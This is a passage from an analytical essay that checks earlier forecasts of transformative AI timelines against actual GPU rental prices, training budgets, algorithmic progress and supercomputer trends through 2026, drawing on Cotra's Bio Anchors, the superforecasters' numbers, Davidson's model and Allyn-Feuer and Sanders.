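| Superforecasters in 2022, for the end of 2024 | 7 × 10^17 |
| Cotra in 2022, for 2025 | 38 × 10^17 |
| H100 in May 2023, at $4.76 an hour | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| H100 in October 2025, at $1.70 | 7.0 × 10^17 |
| H100 in October 2026, at $2.74 | 4.3 × 10^17 |
| B300 in November 2026, at $10.85 | 2.8 × 10^17 |

Cotra's original forecast was too low by less than a factor of two in October 2025, and a year later it was almost exactly right. Adjusting for inflation since 2020 would raise the later figures by about a quarter. The corrected forecast of 2022 was too high for anyone who rents chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the lowest possible cost of owning and powering an H100 at about $1 an hour. At that price and half of peak speed, a dollar buys 1.8 × 10^18 operations, less than half of the corrected forecast.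 A company that owned its chips at that cost would have come close to the corrected forecast only if it also trained in 8-bit numbers.

Hadshar judged in 2023 that the superforecasters' figure was already too low, because the best GPU was estimated to deliver 4.2 × 10^18 operations per dollar. But to reach that number, an H100 bought for $30,000 would have to run at its full 16-bit peak for four years without a break, on free electricity. The superforecasters did well when judged against the price of rented computing, though partly by luck. Participants complained in written comments that most of the team had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and had predicted prices for 2024 that were higher than those already available.

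The forecast halving times are harder to judge. From the V100 in 2020 to H100 rental prices in October 2025, computing per dollar doubled about every 2.4 years, as Cotra expected. Extending the comparison to October 2026 raises the doubling time to about four years, close to the superforecasters' median. However, one year of shortage is weak evidence about a forecast that runs to 2050, and the earlier estimates from purchase prices, at 1.7 to 3 years, are closer to Cotra's forecast than to the superforecasters' median.

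### The spending forecast

The two forecasts differed much more on budgets. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, which required spending to double about every six months, and she expected slower growth after that. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and she thought a large technology company could borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for a promising enough project. This suggested that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a whole project, including $100 billion on computing for the final training run. Her upper limit for one run was 1 percent of the output of the largest national economy. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of one year's American output, spread over five years.

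The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 was $35 million, with a doubling time of 8.4 years. The high end of their range was $70 million. Some argued that the cost of the largest runs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that interest rates were rising and companies were cutting back, and that a shortage of text would limit developers before a shortage of money did. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train in 2022, the year of the tournament.

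By March 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had a machine called Colossus with hardware worth about $7 billion. If such a machine lasts four years, a 100-day training run uses about $480 million of that hardware's value. By this estimate, Cotra's $1 billion was about twice too high and the superforecasters' median about 14 times too low. The amount of computation used in training also roughly fits Cotra's forecast. The first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 operations to train was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, while Cotra's inputs implied that 4 × 10^26 operations would be affordable that year.

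With the superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model, the chance that someone can afford a transformative AI by 2050 falls from 46 to 20 percent. The difference in spending growth matters most, followed by the difference in price declines. The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, which offsets part of the drop. The 20 percent still relies on Cotra's anchors, so it is not the superforecasters' own forecast. They were even more sceptical when asked about AI directly.

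### The retrospective of February 2026

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviewed the model and found that Cotra's inputs for price and spending were close to correct, but that she had left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was in algorithms, which she had expected to improve by about 30 percent a year. Astral Codex Ten uses an estimate of 200 percent a year, or a yearly tripling, for the actual improvement.

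Cotra said she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the operations needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, or fell 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers could improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a general ability. The study's rate was more accurate than her slower one. The threefold figure is open to dispute, because analyses that hold the model's size and training text fixed, like those cited for the GPT-2 speed contest, give about 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year.

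Astral Codex Ten multiplies the factors together and estimates that effective computing (operations adjusted for better algorithms) was expected to grow 3.6-fold a year and actually grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. This share is uncertain because the essay also gives 3.6 as the actual growth of computing before adjusting for algorithms, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. If the expected growth was 2.5-fold, as in the original version of a related model by Tom Davidson, algorithms account for closer to 60 percent of the gap and faster growth in computing accounts for the rest.

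Davidson's model, which adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development, shows more clearly how far each correction moves the date. John Crox changed two things in a recalculation that arrives at 2030, but Astral Codex Ten, which cites it, attributes the date to better growth rates.

| Version of Davidson's model | Year in which AI can automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | about 2040 |
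| Faster growth in computing and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower computing requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |
| Average of an aggressive (2026), a central (2027–28) and a conservative (2035) scenario | 2030 |

The second change assumes that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which lowers the computing needed for full automation by a factor of about 5,000. That percentage is a guess, and it alone shifts the date more than the measured growth rates do. At least if Davidson's model is a fair guide, it is therefore too strong to claim, as the essay does, that correcting the algorithm figure alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close.

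*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that the anchors span more than 20 orders of magnitude, so the model should hardly reduce anyone's uncertainty. Faster growth makes this problem smaller, because covering 20 orders of magnitude takes 36 years if computing grows 3.6-fold a year but 19 years if it grows 10.7-fold. The blogger nostalgebraist thought the model did little more than assume that Moore's law would continue. Cheaper chips accounted for less of the growth in computing than that criticism supposed, because companies also bought many more chips.

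### Why spending mattered more than price

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected public data on 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025 and measured the growth of those that ranked among the ten fastest when they began operating.

| Leading AI supercomputers | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Speed (16-bit) | 2.5× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× |
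| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9× |
| Power | 2.0× |

Dividing growth in speed by growth in cost gives a 1.32-fold yearly gain in speed per dollar. This gain doubles speed per dollar every 2.5 years, the same doubling time as Cotra's. At these rates, speed rises 244-fold over six years, with a factor of 5 from cheaper computing and a factor of 47 from larger budgets.

If the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.2 years, which is typical of the GPU price estimates, a buyer with a fixed budget waits about 22 years for a thousand times more computing. The leading machines' computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, so they gain that much in about 7.5 years.

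The difference between companies and governments also suggests that money was the cause. Both could buy the same chips, but the speed of the fastest company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the fastest public ones. In March 2025, El Capitan, the largest public system, had 22 percent of Colossus's speed.

Pilz and colleagues expect nine out of ten of their cost figures to be within a factor of three of the truth, and their data cover perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Spending mattered even more when only the leading machines of 2019 and 2025 are compared. Colossus had 57 times the speed of the US government's Summit and cost 35 times as much, so speed per dollar rose just 1.6-fold in almost six years. Governments often get large discounts, which may explain some of the difference from the broader data.

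The computing used in the largest training runs grew four to five times a year, faster than the machines did, because companies also trained in formats with fewer bits and made runs about 1.4 times longer each year. Runs can't keep lengthening at this rate for long, since the largest run of 2030 would take 16 months.

### Spending in 2026

Spending on computing has kept growing quickly, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These budgets cover research and serving customers as well as training, so they aren't comparable with Cotra's $1 billion for one run. The trend that Pilz and colleagues found implies that a leading machine in June 2026 would have hardware costing about $14 billion and need 600 megawatts of power. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter, nearly $10 billion, would cover about 70 percent of that hardware.

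Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions a leading model now costs, and judges that three of them have little to show for it.

Cotra's model treats price and spending as separate inputs, but in 2026 they affected each other. Chip and memory factories take years to build, so when several companies multiply their budgets at once, part of the money goes into higher prices. A company that rented H100s at October 2026 prices with four times its budget of a year earlier got only about 2.5 times as much computing. Large customers with long contracts did better. A buyer whose budget stayed the same got about 40 percent less computing than a year earlier, and other buyers' spending was a main cause.

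### The argument against transformative AI by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, used many of the same hardware trends to reach a very different conclusion. They entered their paper in an Open Philanthropy contest, which asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They took that cost to mean less than $25 an hour. They divided the path to such AI into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded.

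| Step by 2043 | Probability | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | Much progress on software and office work |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | True for much work with text and code, open for physical skills |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Met for some tasks, far from nearly all |
| Cheap and capable robots | 60% | Still well behind |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | Fast growth, with shortages |
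| No derailment by regulation, AI-advised caution, war, pandemic or depression (five steps) | 38% together | None so far |

The product is 0.4 percent. The lowest figure, for running costs, comes from comparing chips with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain does 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. An H100 does about 10^15 useful operations per second, and they assumed a price of $2.50 an hour at large scale. Matching a brain would therefore cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Lowering that to $25 an hour requires an improvement of about five orders of magnitude.

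They expected hardware to provide less than two of those five. Computing per dollar had risen 2.1-fold in three years from the A100 to the H100, or about 27 percent a year. They allowed 15 years for improvement at that rate, which gives a gain of about 38-fold, and kept the last five years for mass production. They doubted that this pace would last. The H100 has 50 percent more transistors per unit of area than the A100, but the price per transistor had not fallen. Part of the gain in speed also came from a 40 percent increase in clock rate, which chip makers could hardly repeat.

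Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's view of hardware is close to Cotra's, whose halving time gives a 64-fold improvement over the same 15 years. They disagree mainly about the brain, which Cotra put at about 10^15 operations per second. If she is right, a single H100 is enough, and the $25 target was within reach in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reasoned that a neuron is about a thousand times more complex than the simple units in a neural network, and that it computes about a hundred times a second to determine whether it fires, even if it fires only once.

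The final 0.4 percent depends on requiring ten things to go right, and slow price declines are not the main reason it is so low. If the running-cost step were certain to succeed, the product would rise only to 2.5 percent, and if enough chips and power were certain as well, to 5.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low result, but they denied having left out other paths or having overlooked that success in one step makes success in others more likely. Someone who thinks capable AI would help design robots and build factories will want to assign higher probabilities to those steps.

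The paper's price of $2.50 an hour for an H100 was close to the average rent in October 2026. Its forecast that performance per dollar would grow by 27 percent a year was too low up to 2025, when growth was 40 percent or more, and too high for the year after that. Its estimate of brain-scale computing has been a worse guide to what useful AI needs. A model that uses 55 billion parameters for each token and writes 20 tokens a second does about 2 trillion operations per second, about one 45-millionth of the paper's lower figure. Models of roughly that size already write working software. This doesn't refute the estimate, which is for nearly all human work, including physical work, and 17 years remain before the deadline.

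The second step is now much less convincing for office work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared training an AI to raising a child, who learns one attempt at a time for 20 to 30 years, and thought a faster way to train one was less likely than not. Developers now train language models in months, on existing text and on simulated tasks that many copies attempt in parallel. The comparison is still reasonable for skills that an AI can only practise in the physical world.

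### How long spending can outgrow prices

*Transformative AI and Compute* collects several earlier predictions that this growth would end, including a 2018 calculation by Ryan Carey that the trend in spending would stop within 3.5 to 10 years, and a 2020 paper by Neil Thompson and colleagues that called the trend economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. Carey's range runs until 2028, so it may still prove right. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that growth in computing will start slowing around 2029.

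Pilz and colleagues calculated that if growth continued at the rates they found, the leading machine of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. Its speed would be 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, roughly the combined speed of all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. This comparison is based on Epoch AI's count of 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 GPUs, which provided about 40 percent of that combined speed.

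They consider power the tightest limit. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and no known industrial site uses that much. In early 2025 the largest data centre campuses drew hundreds of megawatts. Permits, grid equipment and local opposition cause delays that a larger budget can't shorten much. However, a company can spread the power across several sites, as Google and OpenAI have reportedly done to train models. Computing per watt also grows by a factor of 1.34 each year, but the 9-gigawatt figure already includes this gain.

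Chips look easier to get. If production grows 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year, factories will make 7 million to 144 million AI chips in 2030, and the leading machine would use 1 to 27 percent of them. But a finished processor also needs memory, and until the large new memory factories open, mostly from 2028, extra spending may raise prices more than it raises output.

Whether spending on AI computing keeps growing depends on how much AI earns. Those who expect growth to continue can point to how quickly large budgets became normal. In 2025 Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure and Amazon more than $100 billion, while OpenAI announced a project of up to $500 billion over four years. The superforecasters who criticized Cotra's forecast had thought $70 million was a high estimate for one training run. Those who doubt that growth will continue can argue that budgets this large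 soon exceed a company's cash, so it must borrow against future sales, and lenders can withdraw long before engineers run out of ideas. Buildings add about $10 billion per gigawatt, or $90 billion for the machine projected for 2030. Pilz and colleagues accept that all these trends depend on AI producing enough economic value to justify the investment.

Spending can't keep growing this fast indefinitely, even with generous lenders. If the hardware cost of the leading machine rises 1.9-fold a year from $7 billion in March 2025, it will reach 1 percent of American output in about 2031. Cotra applied that limit to the cost of a single training run, which uses only part of a machine's life, so by her definition spending would reach the limit around 2035. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, about 3 percent a year. If prices kept halving every 2.5 years, affordable computing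 would then grow by 36 percent a year instead of 150 percent, and another thousandfold increase would take 22 years.
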